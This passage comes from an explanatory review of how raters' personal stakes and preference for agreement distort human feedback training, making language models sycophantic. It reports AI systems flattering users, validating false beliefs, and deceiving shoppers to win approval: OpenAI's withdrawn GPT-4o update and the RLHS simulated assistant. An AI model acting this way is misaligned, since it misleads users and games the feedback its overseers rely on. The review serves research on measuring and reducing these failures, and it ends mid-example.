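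Accuracy is unlikely to explain the difference between the two systems, since Grok agreed with human fact-checkers on 54.5% of a sample of 100 posts and Perplexity on 57.7%. But Grok belongs to a company run by Elon Musk, a prominent ally of Donald Trump, so Democrats and Republicans may sincerely disagree about how reliable it is. The result therefore fits both motivated judgement and different beliefs about the source.

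People don't always divide by party over AI in general. In *The effects of different fact-checking interventions on engagement with political misinformation*, Hegemann showed 1,450 Republicans a simulated social media feed containing true and false political statements. According to the LSE USAPP blog (2025), fact-checks worked on them, "especially if done by AI". The experiment measured whether people engaged with posts, not how they rated the fact-checks, and it had no Democrats for comparison. But it suggests that Republican leaders' complaints about "woke AI" had not made their voters dismiss every AI fact-check.

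### Partisans may be rating different answers

Democrats and Republicans may get different answers to the same question in ordinary use. The Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026) describes a test with 160 ChatGPT users in five American states in the last days before the November 2026 midterm elections. Each person asked the same election questions in their own account, twice with ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations on and twice with it off.

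The answers moved 0.10 standard deviations towards the user's own party when memory was on (p < 0.05). Two AI judges measured the slant without knowing which answers drew on memory. The difference was subtle and came mostly from what the answers emphasised. ChatGPT openly recommended a candidate in only 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice. The results are preliminary, and Hall warns that AI models' judgements of political slant often differ from those of ordinary Americans.

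Even a small difference of this kind complicates research on users' ratings. If Democrats and Republicans both give their answers a thumbs-up, they may be approving different texts, each slightly tilted towards the person rating it. To measure the effect of a rater's stake, researchers would need to show each answer to people from both parties and to people who support neither.

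## Whether the distortion reaches the trained model

A biased rating matters to other users only if it changes how the trained model answers them. That depends mainly on whether the raters want the same thing. When a developer collects ratings from many raters with different stakes, their biases can largely cancel out. But if the raters share a slight preference, training can turn it into a strong habit in the model.

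### When stakes cancel and when they add up

Suppose reply A is worse than reply B, and disinterested raters would score it 0.5 lower. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, they choose A in 38% of comparisons. Now give each rater a stake that adds 1.0 to the score of whichever reply they want to win. If every rater wants A, it moves from 0.5 behind to 0.5 ahead and wins 62% of comparisons. If half the raters want A and half want B, the result is

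$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\sigma(-0.5 + 1.0) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\sigma(-0.5 - 1.0) = \tfrac{1}{2}(0.62 + 0.18) = 0.40.$$

With opposed stakes, A wins 40% of comparisons instead of 38%, so the preference for B is weaker but still there. If everyone who doesn't want A wants B, A pulls ahead only when about 72% of raters want it. If the others have no stake, just over half is enough. The arithmetic is the same whether raters believe their ratings or misreport on purpose.

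When raters share a stake, collecting more ratings doesn't correct the distortion. The standard error of the 62% figure falls from about 5 percentage points with 100 comparisons to about half a point with 10,000, so the developer only becomes surer of the wrong preference. The same is true of the strain that Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk describe, and they add that checking whether raters agree with one another would not remove an error the raters share.

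The next step is to train the language model on the reward model's scores. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse what happens there. In the ideal case, training changes the probability of each reply $y$ as follows:

$$\pi_{\text{new}}(y) \propto \pi_{\text{old}}(y)\, e^{\beta r(y)}.$$

Here $\pi_{\text{old}}$ and $\pi_{\text{new}}$ are the probabilities before and after training, $r(y)$ is the reply's score, and $\beta$ is how hard the developer pushes for high scores. The table applies the formula to a model that gives only A and B, equally often before training.

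| Raters | A wins comparisons | Learned score of A minus B | Model gives A, mild training ($\beta = 1$) | Model gives A, strong training ($\beta = 4$) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No stake | 38% | −0.50 | 38% | 12% |
| Half want A, half want B | 40% | −0.40 | 40% | 17% |
| All want A | 62% | +0.50 | 62% | 88% |

Strong training exaggerates whatever preference the reward model has learned, good or bad. If the raters have no stake in the result, the trained model almost never gives the worse reply. If they all want A, a reply that wins 62% of comparisons makes up 88% of the trained model's replies.

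The bad reply ends up less common after training if the model rarely gave it before. If the model in the last row had started by giving A only 1% of the time, strong training would raise that to about 7%. Shapira and colleagues conclude that a model that is confident of the right answer, whatever the user thinks, has little sycophancy for training to amplify.

### Why users' stakes tend to point the same way

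The effects of raters' stakes can cancel out when people with opposed wishes rate the same outputs. For example, a developer could ask Democratic and Republican contractors to compare the same two summaries of a debate. But users mostly rate replies in their own conversations. If one user wants to hear that his story is good and another wants to hear that her business plan is sound, neither has any reason to rate down the reply the other prefers.

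The reward model's input includes the user's message as well as the reply, so it can learn from both ratings that a reply scores well if it tells the user what they hope to hear. In this sense all such users want reply A, even though its text is different for each of them. Cheng and colleagues' live chats had this structure, since each person rated a conversation about their own conflict.

The same thing can happen with politics. Suppose a Democrat and a Republican each ask a question that reveals their opinion, and each gives a thumbs-up to a reply that agrees. A reward model trained on both ratings need not favour either party, but it may learn to agree with whoever is asking. Shapira and colleagues point out that a model can learn this rule even when its training data covers both sides of an issue.

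A reward model can learn to please a user only if the conversation shows what the user wants. Suppose the restaurant owner asks where to eat near the station without mentioning that she owns a restaurant there. Her thumbs-up may slightly raise that restaurant's score, but it can't teach the reward model to recommend users' own businesses. Stakes that users reveal, such as a belief stated in the question or a story pasted into the chat, should therefore distort the trained model more than hidden ones.

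Agreeing replies can be preferred in most pairs and still score lower on average than correcting ones, or be preferred in only a minority and score higher. Shapira and colleagues show that the result depends on the average of the log-odds, $\log[P/(1-P)]$, where $P$ is the chance that raters choose the agreeing reply over the correcting one. Suppose that in nine of ten pairs, raters choose the agreeing reply 55% of the time, which gives log-odds of 0.20. In the tenth, the agreeing reply is absurd and raters choose it only 2% of the time, which gives −3.89. The strong rejection of that one reply outweighs the slight preference for the other nine, so the average is −0.21 and the reward model favours correction overall, provided the Bradley-Terry formula describes the raters' choices well.

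### Ratings that reward agreement

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) reports an early test of whether developers' preference data reward agreement. The researchers described each pair of replies in Anthropic's released helpfulness comparisons by 23 features, including whether a reply was truthful and whether it matched the user's beliefs. They then fitted a statistical model to predict the raters' choices from these features. It was right for 71.3% of unseen pairs, about as good as a 52-billion-parameter preference model trained on the same data.

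With other features held equal, raters somewhat favoured replies that matched the user's beliefs, biases and preferences. Such a match was consistently one of the best predictors of their choices. But raters also favoured truthful replies, so when a false reply agreed with the user, the agreement counted for it and the falsehood counted against it.

The same researchers tested assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. According to the summary of *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site, all of them admitted to mistakes they hadn't made, gave biased feedback and repeated users' errors. The assistants were all trained with RLHF, but they also had many other parts of their training in common.

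A later analysis, *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026), found a less consistent effect in human preference data from Anthropic, Chatbot Arena votes and the Community Alignment dataset. Its measure of agreement, unlike the earlier one, took account of whether the user's claim was valid. The replies that raters chose were somewhat more validating on average, but ties were common and the size of the difference varied between datasets. The largest differences often occurred where agreement was appropriate.

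That last finding matters because a user who is right and prefers the reply that says so is a good rater. An average can also hide a strong effect in a small part of the data, such as when users ask about their own conduct. Neither analysis compared raters with a stake to raters without one, so the preference for agreement may come from politeness or from beliefs the rater and the user shared.

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024) examines the next step, training a model for approval, using simulated users. Simulation is a safe way to see what a model might learn to do for a thumbs-up, but the researchers have to decide beforehand how the users will react. Such experiments can therefore show what training can exploit, but they are much weaker evidence of how often real users would reward the resulting behaviour.

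### The GPT-4o update

The best-known case from a real product is the update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025. The update combined several changes, including new ways to use people's feedback, memory of earlier conversations and more recent data. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI judged that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

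A modest change in the weight given to users' ratings can change which reply earns the higher reward. Suppose, as an invented example, that a flattering reply scores 1 point lower than an honest one on the primary signal and 2 points higher on users' ratings. If users' ratings make up 20% of the total reward, the flattering reply is 0.4 points behind (−0.8 + 0.4). If they make up 40%, it is 0.2 points ahead with the same ratings (−0.6 + 0.8).

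Before the release, OpenAI ran an A/B test that gave a small group of users the new version. Thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use suggested that users liked it more than the old one, and OpenAI's automated evaluations also looked generally good. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had not explicitly included sycophancy in their testing and had no evaluation for it at that stage. It released the update because users had responded well.

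OpenAI finished releasing the new version on Friday 25 April. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday the company had decided this was unacceptable. That night it changed the instructions the model receives with every conversation, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI used users' approval twice, first to train the model and then to test it. If users give a thumbs-up to flattery, a model trained on their ratings will flatter them and also do well in a test that counts those ratings. The A/B test therefore could not reveal a fault in the ratings themselves. Some of OpenAI's own testers had doubts, although they might have been expected to want the release to go ahead. They were examining the model's behaviour, whereas most users were presumably trying to get help.

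This case shows that a sycophantic model can pass a test of user approval, but it is weaker evidence that users' ratings made the model sycophantic. OpenAI describes its explanation as an early assessment and says only that each of the changes "may have played a part". Its account does not compare versions trained with and without the thumbs signal. It also reports that memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, though without evidence of a broad effect. Even if the ratings were the cause, people may have liked the agreeable replies for reasons unrelated to any stake in the result.

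### What users of Claude approved of

A study of Anthropic's assistant Claude looked directly at which conversations users approve of. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, used AI classifiers to search 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025 for signs that Claude might distort a user's judgement. They looked for three risks:

- **Beliefs:** Claude might give the user a false picture of reality, for example by confirming a delusion.
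- **Values:** the user might let Claude decide what is right or wrong.
- **Actions:** the user might hand over a personal decision or act, such as writing a message to a partner.

A severe risk to beliefs appeared in 0.076% of conversations (about one in 1,300), and severe risks to values and actions were rarer. Moderate or severe risks appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in under 1% of those about software development, which made up about 40% of all use. When Claude did put users' beliefs at risk, it did so most often by sycophantic validation and rarely by outright invention.

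Sharma and colleagues studied approval in a separate sample of more than 500,000 interactions that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down between late 2024 and late 2025. For all three risks, conversations with a moderate or severe risk received a higher share of thumbs-up than rated conversations overall. The pattern was consistent across subject areas, so it doesn't simply reflect a tendency to rate personal conversations generously.

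The pattern changed in conversations with signs that the harm had already happened. Approval was well below average when users had acted against their own values or adopted a judgement that was not really theirs, but it was still above average when they had taken on a false belief. This is partly because the signs researchers used to identify distorted actions and value judgements often included regret, such as a user saying "it wasn't me" about a message Claude had drafted. People who regret what happened are unlikely to give a thumbs-up, while people who have come to believe something false usually don't know that anything went wrong.

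As a result, people may rate outputs used for training too early, or may never correct their ratings. A woman who likes the message Claude wrote for her may press thumbs-up before she sends it, then regret sending it. A man who believes that his colleagues are spying on him may keep approving of the replies that convinced him.

The study doesn't measure a stake effect, though. Users chose which conversations to rate, each rating covered a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same people would have rated more cautious replies. A person who asks for a finished message and gets a good one may be pleased simply because the message is good. Sharma and colleagues say the ratings could reflect a robust desire to defer to the assistant.

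They also tested whether a preference model had learned the same tendency. They wrote 360 synthetic prompts designed to elicit replies that carried one of the three risks, and generated 32 replies to each with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Then they used *best-of-N* selection, which keeps the reply that the preference model scores highest out of N. A larger N selects more strongly for whatever raises the preference model's score. If the model had learned users' preferences, the share of risky replies should have risen as N grew.

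It neither rose nor fell substantially. The preference model, which Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies, neither strongly rewarded the risky replies nor reliably rejected them. It therefore did not fully reflect users' approval, perhaps because its training also rewarded other qualities. The result is tentative because the prompts were not typical of real use and the AI grader sometimes judged apparently equivalent replies differently.

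### Reward models that exaggerate people's preferences

Amplification can begin before the language model is trained, if the reward model relies on some feature of a reply more than its raters did. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues compared people's choices with a reward model's on pairs of replies that differed mainly in one feature: length, list structure, jargon, vagueness or sycophancy. On average, having more of the feature correlated slightly negatively with people's choices (−0.12) and positively with the reward model's (+0.36).

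The training data suggest a reason. In a sample of 2,500 comparisons, when only one of the two replies used a list or similar structure, raters chose that reply 65.5% of the time. Some of those replies were probably better in other ways too. A reward model that can't easily assess substance may learn to use lists as a sign of quality, and then give higher scores to replies whose lists add nothing. It could exaggerate the value of agreement in the same way, because a reply that agrees with a user who is right is usually also correct.

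For sycophancy, however, the reward models chose the sycophantic reply about as often as people did, or slightly less. General-purpose language models acting as judges chose it about 75 to 85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people. The people were paid participants reading opinionated questions that an AI had generated, so they had no personal stake in being flattered. Their even split suggests that people don't reliably prefer flattery aimed at someone else, although users who had asked the questions themselves might have chosen differently.

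Shapira and colleagues found more mixed results when the user suggested a wrong answer. They took factual questions and added a remark such as "I think the answer is X but I'm really not sure", where X was false. For each question, they generated 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user, then scored them with publicly available reward models. The agreeing replies scored higher on average for roughly 30 to 40% of the questions, and the corrections scored higher for the rest.

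They then used best-of-N selection to see whether these scores predicted behaviour. Choosing from more replies made the selected reply more likely to agree with the user's mistake on questions where agreement scored higher, and less likely to on the others. Selecting for high scores can therefore make a model more sycophantic on some questions and more honest on others. In their experiments, a model was more sycophantic overall after reinforcement learning than before. But the questions were mostly about general knowledge, and few raters would have had much of a stake in the answers, so the scores probably reflect a general habit of rewarding agreement.

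### Random errors and errors in one direction

If stakes corrupt only some ratings, the damage depends on how many wrong labels a reward model can tolerate. Wu (2026) tested this in *Aligning to Illusions* by training reward models on about 160,000 comparisons from Anthropic's preference data, after swapping the "chosen" and "rejected" labels on some of them. Wu then measured the *reward margin*, which is how much higher the reward model scores the reply people originally chose than the one they rejected.

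The margin fell by half when 16.3% of the labels were wrong for a model with 86 million parameters, and when 32.6% were wrong for one with 2 billion. A common check, the proportion of pairs that the reward model puts in the right order, fell by only 0.9 percentage points when a tenth of the labels were wrong, so a developer who relied on it might not notice the damage.

Wu also used the damaged reward models for best-of-N selection among 64 replies to each of 200 prompts. When half the labels were wrong, the selected replies scored no better than randomly picked ones under a reward model trained on the original labels. But the damaged model's own scores kept rising as it chose from more replies, which made the selected replies appear to be improving.

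These thresholds do not apply directly to raters with a stake, because Wu swapped labels at random. In his main experiment, an error was as likely to hurt a flattering reply as to help it. Random errors weaken a preference but do not reverse it until more than half the labels are wrong. As the errors increased, Wu's models lost confidence but did not learn the opposite preference.

Errors that all favour the same reply can reverse a preference with far fewer wrong labels than random errors can. In the earlier example, disinterested raters choose reply A over reply B in 38% of comparisons. If a developer swaps 30% of the labels at random, A's share rises to 45% and B still wins. If raters instead pick A regardless of quality in 30% of comparisons, A's share rises to 57%, and the reward model learns to score the worse reply higher. Only about 19% of the labels have changed, because raters would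 have chosen A anyway in some of those comparisons.

| Change to the ratings | Labels that change | A wins |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 38% |
| 30% swapped at random | 30% | 45% |
| 30% of raters always choose A | 19% | 56% |

One of Wu's variations comes closer to the effect of a stake. He swapped 30% of the labels again, but only among the clearest comparisons or only among the closest ones. Errors in clear comparisons left most of the signal intact, while errors in close ones nearly destroyed it. A stake should mostly change choices between replies of similar quality, so its errors would fall where Wu found the most damage. But these swaps didn't consistently favour one kind of reply either, so they can't show whether a reward model would learn to flatter.

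### The link that remains an inference

The later steps from a rater's wish to a model's behaviour have better support than the earlier ones. Shapira and colleagues prove when a preference in the comparisons carries over to the reward model, and their experiments confirm that optimising harder for high scores then strengthens it. Their proofs assume unlimited data and ideal training, which no developer has. Analyses of preference data have also found that raters often favour agreement, though not in all the data and sometimes for good reason.

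The evidence is weakest at the first step, because nobody in these studies trained one model on ratings from people with a stake and another on disinterested ratings of the same replies. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that a model will become more sycophantic if the people who wrote the prompts rate the replies than if strangers do, but they did not test it.

By their reasoning, a user who writes a mistaken belief into the question may sincerely prefer the reply that repeats it, even without wanting it to be true, and a stranger is less likely to share the mistake. If the conjecture were confirmed, developers would have a reason to be wary of ratings from people who wrote the prompts, but they would not know whether those people wanted the reply to be true or already believed it.

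## Remedies and what they cost

A developer that suspects raters' stakes are skewing its data can replace the raters, pay them differently, ask them later, combine their ratings differently or correct for the bias during training. The best choice depends on why the ratings are skewed. Strategyproof methods remove the reward for lying, but they don't help when raters believe their own skewed ratings. Most of the evidence for these remedies is indirect, because the studies did not randomly assign people a stake in AI outputs and then try to remove its effect.

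### Asking someone with nothing to gain

A stranger has no reason to want the man's short story to be good, so a stranger's ratings should be free of both motivated judgement and deliberate misreporting. In a study by Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, paid participants with no personal stake chose flattering replies only about half the time, but the study had no comparison group of users who were being flattered themselves.

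Replacing raters who have a stake with strangers can lose context. Suppose reply B is better for the user than reply A by 0.5 in the Bradley-Terry formula. A user whose stake adds 1.0 to A's score picks B 38% of the time. A stranger who notices only half of B's advantage picks it 56% of the time, so a reward model trained on many such strangers' choices still learns the right order. But a stranger who doesn't know the fact that makes B better, such as that a rival restaurant has closed, may think A is better by 0.5. He is then wrong as often as the user with the stake. If the second view is right, and interested raters mostly know more, replacing them makes the data worse.

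A developer could ask the user to write down her aims and the relevant facts before she sees either reply, then have a stranger rate the replies against her notes. The notes would give the stranger some of the context he would otherwise lack. The user can't tailor them to a reply she hasn't read, but if she is asking about a quarrel, her account may already be one-sided. She would also have to let the stranger read her conversation.

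If the developer has to keep the same raters, it can sometimes hide which side an output favours. Chatbot Arena's voters compare unnamed models, and in the lawsuit experiment the two sides' estimates were closer together when people learned their side late. But hiding a source's name also hides its record, which can be a good reason to trust or doubt it. Often the text itself shows which side it favours. A rater can see that a summary says her preferred candidate won the debate, and disguising that would change the output she is supposed to judge.

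### Paying for correct answers

Paying for accuracy should work best on people who know the truth but don't report it. American Democrats and Republicans often give different answers to factual questions, such as whether the budget deficit rose under a particular president. Two studies tested how much of this disagreement comes from people not reporting what they know. In *Partisan Bias in Factual Beliefs about Politics*, Bullock, Gerber and colleagues (2015) offered some participants small rewards for correct answers, and the gap between the parties shrank by more than half. When they also paid a smaller amount for answering "don't know", it shrank by about 80%.

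Prior, Sood and Khanna (*You Cannot Be Serious*, 2015) asked nationally representative samples about economic conditions. Paying respondents for accuracy reduced the partisan gap in their answers, and so did an on-screen appeal to answer accurately. They conclude that many partisans treat a factual question about the economy as a request for their opinion unless something prompts them to take it literally. A developer could show raters a similar appeal at almost no cost.

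These results support the view that people with a stake misreport their beliefs, at least in surveys, where a wrong answer has no consequences for them. The response to paying for "don't know" suggests that other participants did not know the answer and guessed in their party's favour. The gap that remained after payment could reflect motivated judgement or different information. Some participants may also have given the answer they expected the researchers to mark as correct, which would narrow the gap without revealing what they believed.

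Payment is less promising against sincere bias. In Mayraz's study, larger bonuses did not reduce wishful thinking about wheat prices, and Engelmann and colleagues found that higher pay helped only when effort could improve accuracy.

A developer could pay raters of AI output for accuracy by mixing in some pairs of answers that it has already checked. If one comparison in 20 is a check and a correct choice on a check earns £1, a rater who can't tell which comparisons are checks gains an average of 5p per comparison by answering honestly. That may be enough for a contractor with a slight preference, but it wouldn't be enough for a restaurant owner who thought her rating would bring in even one extra customer.

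The main cost is preparing the correct answers. This is easiest for questions about dates and sums, where a rater's stake can distort judgement least. Questions about the quality of a story may not have correct answers. The developer could instead pay raters for agreeing with its own staff, but that would give them a reason to predict what the staff think.

### Rating after the consequences are known

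People may also rate a reply too highly because it has misled them about what will happen next. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) proposes collecting the rating after the user has acted on the reply and seen the result. Suppose a shopper wants a television with 8K resolution, and none of the three on sale has it. An honest assistant tells her so, and she buys nothing. A dishonest one says the second television has it, and she buys that one. She will probably prefer the dishonest assistant if she rates the conversation immediately, but she will prefer the honest one if she waits until she has used the television.

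The difference between the two ratings can be written as

$$\text{immediate rating} \approx \mathbb{E}_{s \sim b}[U(s)], \qquad \text{hindsight rating} \approx \mathbb{E}_{s \sim P}[U(s)],$$

where $s$ is the state of the world and $U(s)$ is how much the user benefits in that state. The symbol $b$ stands for what she believes after reading the reply, and $P$ for a forecast made without reference to the reply. An assistant can raise the immediate rating by making $b$ more optimistic. That has no effect on $P$, so the hindsight rating gives it no reason to exaggerate.

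Real consequences can take months and may harm people, so Liang and colleagues simulated them. One language model, Llama 3.1 70B, played the shopper, simulated what happened after the purchase and rated the conversation. They used 10,000 of its comparisons to train smaller models as shopping assistants. Training on immediate ratings raised simulated satisfaction but lowered the shopper's actual benefit, while training on hindsight ratings raised both.

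Two hundred people then shopped with one of two assistants, each trained on a different kind of rating. A shopper's benefit was −1 if the purchase lacked the required feature, 0 if they bought nothing, and up to 1 for the cheapest suitable item.

| | Assistant trained on immediate ratings | Assistant trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction straight after the conversation (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
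| Satisfaction after learning the result (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Actual benefit (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

People were about equally satisfied with both assistants right after the conversation. A developer who measured only immediate approval, as OpenAI largely did with GPT-4o, would have missed the difference.

The experiment mainly addresses missing information, since the shoppers' false beliefs came from the assistant, not from wishful thinking. Hindsight should also reduce motivated judgement when the result is hard to deny, such as whether a television has 8K resolution. It should help less with the short story, because the writer can blame a rejection on the editor's taste. Hindsight doesn't stop a rater from misreporting to change the model's later behaviour.

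Waiting also loses ratings from people who never come back, and luck affects the ratings that remain. A good business plan can fail, and its owner may then mark down advice that was sound when she received it. Simulation avoids the wait, but the ratings are only as good as the simulated outcomes. The people in this study tested the finished assistants, so the experiment doesn't show how well training on real people's delayed ratings would work.

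### Panels drawn from both sides

When raters want opposite results, a developer can show the same outputs to equal numbers from each side and average their ratings. Community Notes, the fact-checking system on the social network X, uses a stricter rule. Users write notes that add context to posts, and X displays a note only if other users who usually disagree with each other rate it as helpful.

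The system predicts how rater $u$ will rate note $n$ with the formula

$$\hat{r}_{un} = \mu + i_u + i_n + f_u f_n.$$

Here $\mu$ is a baseline for all ratings, $i_u$ is how generous the rater is, and $i_n$ is how helpful the note is regardless of viewpoint. The numbers $f_u$ and $f_n$ place the rater and the note on a scale of opinion, and their product is positive when both are on the same side. The algorithm estimates all of these from the ratings alone, so raters don't have to state their politics. *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (2026) explains that a note counts as helpful if $i_n$ is at least 0.40. Approval that comes only from the note's own side raises $f_n$ rather than $i_n$.

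Suppose 80% of raters are on the left, at +1 on the scale, and 20% are on the right, at −1. If $\mu$ and $i_u$ add up to 0.2 for everyone, and we ignore the penalties that keep the estimates small, the formula gives these results:

| Invented example | Left approves | Right approves | Plain average | $f_n$ | $i_n$ | Displayed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Note that pleases the left | 90% | 20% | 76% | 0.35 | 0.35 | No |
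| Note that both sides accept | 70% | 70% | 70% | 0 | 0.50 | Yes |

A plain average would favour the first note, because most raters are on the left. The Community Notes rule favours the second because it discounts one-sided approval, whatever the cause. It can therefore limit the effect of loyalty whether or not raters are sincere. Similar rules can work outside fact-checking. *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground* (2025) describes a project that used such rules to rank statements by Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders. A developer could score AI answers to political questions in the same way.

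The rule does not correct for a stake that both sides share. If people on the left and right all like flattery, their approval counts as agreement across the divide. *Two Fault Lines* (2026) notes that X's official version uses only one scale, so it may also miss a stake unrelated to the main political division. The rule, like the median, also needs several people to rate each output.

The rule can also reject a correct answer. If 90% of one side and 20% of the other approve of a true statement about vaccines, the statement gets the same score as the first note in the table. When one side is better informed, requiring both to agree discards what that side knows.

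A separate change on X shows the risk of rewarding agreement. In September 2022 the platform introduced a score that rises when a contributor's rating matches a note's eventual status, and new contributors need a minimum score before they can write notes. *Auditing the Auditors* (Alimohammadi, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared ratings before and after the change. Among 1,202 contributors active in both periods, the correlation between how closely a note matched their viewpoint and how they rated it fell from 0.79 to 0.53. The share of raters on the minority side fell from 41.6% to 36.2%. The share of minority raters' ratings that went to controversial notes fell by 7.5 percentage points relative to other raters.

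If contributors rate in a less partisan way because they are predicting the verdict instead of judging the note, their ratings add little information, and the platform loses the disagreement it needs. The evidence is observational, and X relaxed its definition of a helpful note at about the same time.

Alimohammadi and colleagues propose giving more weight to raters whose ratings are predictable given their viewpoint, even if they often disagree with the majority. In tests on later ratings, this reduced the median prediction error by 28% and the mean error by 6%. However, a rater with a steady stake in the result can also be predictable, and so could get more weight. Predicting ratings more accurately also doesn't necessarily mean judging quality better.

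### Making raters hear the other case

Motivated raters look for flaws mainly in answers they dislike. In a *debate*, two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a human judge decides between them, so the judge hears objections to a favoured answer without having to look for them. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) tested this on people with strong beliefs about COVID-19.

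They surveyed 650 candidates and selected 68 judges, 34 with mainstream views and 34 who were sceptical of the scientific consensus. The judges assessed claims from a set of 121 that experts had checked against scientific papers. One claim was that homemade cloth masks block airborne bacteria and viruses less well than surgical masks.

Each judge first said whether a claim was true and how confident they were. They then either watched two copies of GPT-4o debate it or talked to a single copy that argued for one answer, which was right about half the time. Both formats lasted three rounds, and in both the judge could ask questions and the AI had relevant sources to cite. Afterwards the judge answered again. The table covers 448 debates and 448 conversations with a single adviser.

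| Judges | Debate: accuracy before | Debate: accuracy after | Single adviser: accuracy before | Single adviser: accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 64.2% | 71.1% | 63.4% | 55.9% |
| Sceptical | 62.0% | 69.0% | 59.3% | 64.3% |
| All | 63.2% | 70.1% | 61.4% | 60.0% |

Debate made both mainstream and sceptical judges about seven percentage points more accurate. Mainstream judges were 15.2 points more accurate after debate than after hearing from a single adviser. Sceptical judges were 4.7 points more accurate, but that difference could be chance (p = 0.2). The difference among mainstream judges was large partly because the single adviser misled them so badly. When they started with the right answer and the adviser argued for the wrong one, they kept the right answer only 39.5% of the time.

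*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar benefit from a larger experiment, with 507 people across five conditions. The questions covered little-known scientific and technical developments, and about half the participants began with a false belief about the topic. Among people who each read one debate, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% (p = .028). Accuracy did not improve with a single adviser (51.3% before, 48.8% after). The debate group began below the 50% expected from guessing, so its final accuracy was less impressive than the gain suggests.

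Combining several people's answers after a debate helped more. When Carro and colleagues weighted each vote by the judge's confidence, group accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. Letting judges discuss the debate with one another added nothing.

These experiments mostly address disagreement that comes from differences in raters' beliefs or information. The judges had strong or mistaken beliefs, but the researchers gave them no reason to want a particular answer. Debate might also reduce motivated judgement by making a welcome conclusion harder to justify, but it can't stop a rater from lying about which side won.

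Debate sessions in Rahman and colleagues' study averaged about 11 minutes, so using debate for tens of thousands of comparisons would be expensive. Replacing the human judges with AI would be cheaper, but the evidence on whether it works is mixed. In the same study, AI judges that imitated the participants' backgrounds and beliefs were right 78.5% of the time, more often than the participants were. Carro and colleagues found that debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8% to 90.4% but may have lowered Claude Sonnet 4's from 85.3% to 78.9% (p = .068).

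Debate also needs a question that has two opposing answers, one of them correct. Two systems could argue about whether a story's plot makes sense, but a debate can't settle whether the writer would benefit more from encouragement or criticism.

### Discounting suspect comparisons

A developer who already has biased ratings can try to reduce their influence during training. A method published in May 2026 does this by changing how reliable the Bradley-Terry formula assumes each comparison to be. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, use a version of the formula with an extra term, $\beta$:

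$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \sigma\big(\beta\,(r_A - r_B)\big), \qquad \beta = \sigma\big(k(\theta - D)\big).$$

A rater's choice is good evidence about quality when $\beta$ is high and little better than a coin toss when $\beta$ is near zero. Developers usually use one value for every comparison. In this method, an AI judge reads the question, both answers and the rater's choice, and estimates the probability $D$ that the choice reflects a cognitive bias. The threshold $\theta$ sets how high $D$ must be before the choice loses much of its influence, and $k$ sets how sharply that influence falls.

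With invented settings of $k = 10$ and $\theta = 0.5$, a choice with a 10% probability of being biased gets a $\beta$ of 0.98, and one with a 90% probability gets 0.02. If the two answers currently have equal scores, the first choice changes those scores about 55 times as much as the second.

The researchers tested the method on about 29,000 cases designed to expose errors such as anchoring, using simulated raters who preferred the biased answer three times out of four. At that ratio, the biased labels outweigh the sound ones unless each biased label counts for less than a third as much as a sound one. The model answered correctly 1.8% of the time after ordinary training with a fixed $\beta$ and 67.6% of the time with the adjusted $\beta$, compared with 42.4% for a model with no such training. When five labels in six were biased, the adjusted method's accuracy fell to 53.5%.

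The method depends on the AI judge recognising the bias. For the 21 types of bias that the judge detected with more than 85% accuracy, the correct-answer rate was over 80 percentage points higher than with ordinary training. For the four types it detected with less than 55% accuracy, the gain was at most one point. The researchers also needed some examples with known answers to choose $k$ and $\theta$ and to correct for types of bias that the judge consistently got backwards.

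A stake would be harder to detect than anchoring, because it depends on who the rater is. The AI judge can't detect that a rater owns the restaurant she chose unless the conversation reveals it. If a rater says he wrote the story, the judge could treat his every preference for praise as suspect. But his choices don't show whether he overrates praise or benefits from it, so the method would sometimes discount a legitimate preference.

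Horter and colleagues acknowledge a risk of paternalism when an AI overrides what people say they prefer. They say they intervene only where long-running psychological research shows that people choose less rationally. This is a good defence when the question has a correct answer, as in cases of the gambler's fallacy, but a much weaker one when people are choosing between two styles of feedback.

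### Scoring replies against written criteria

Instead of looking for biased raters, a developer can look for the behaviour that their bias rewards. Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026), in *From Constitutions to Control*, described a way to do this in September 2026. They turned the principles that Anthropic publishes for Claude into 329 written criteria, such as whether a reply overstates its certainty, and used 89 of them in their experiments. An AI judge scores each reply on every criterion, and the reward is a weighted sum of the scores:

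$$r(y) = \sum_j w_j\, s_j(y),$$

where $s_j(y)$ is the score of reply $y$ on criterion $j$ and $w_j$ is that criterion's weight. The initial weights come from preference data, so they show what the preferences reward. The developer can then change them.

In the following invented example, the preference data reward sycophancy with a weight of +0.6. The developer changes it to −0.6.

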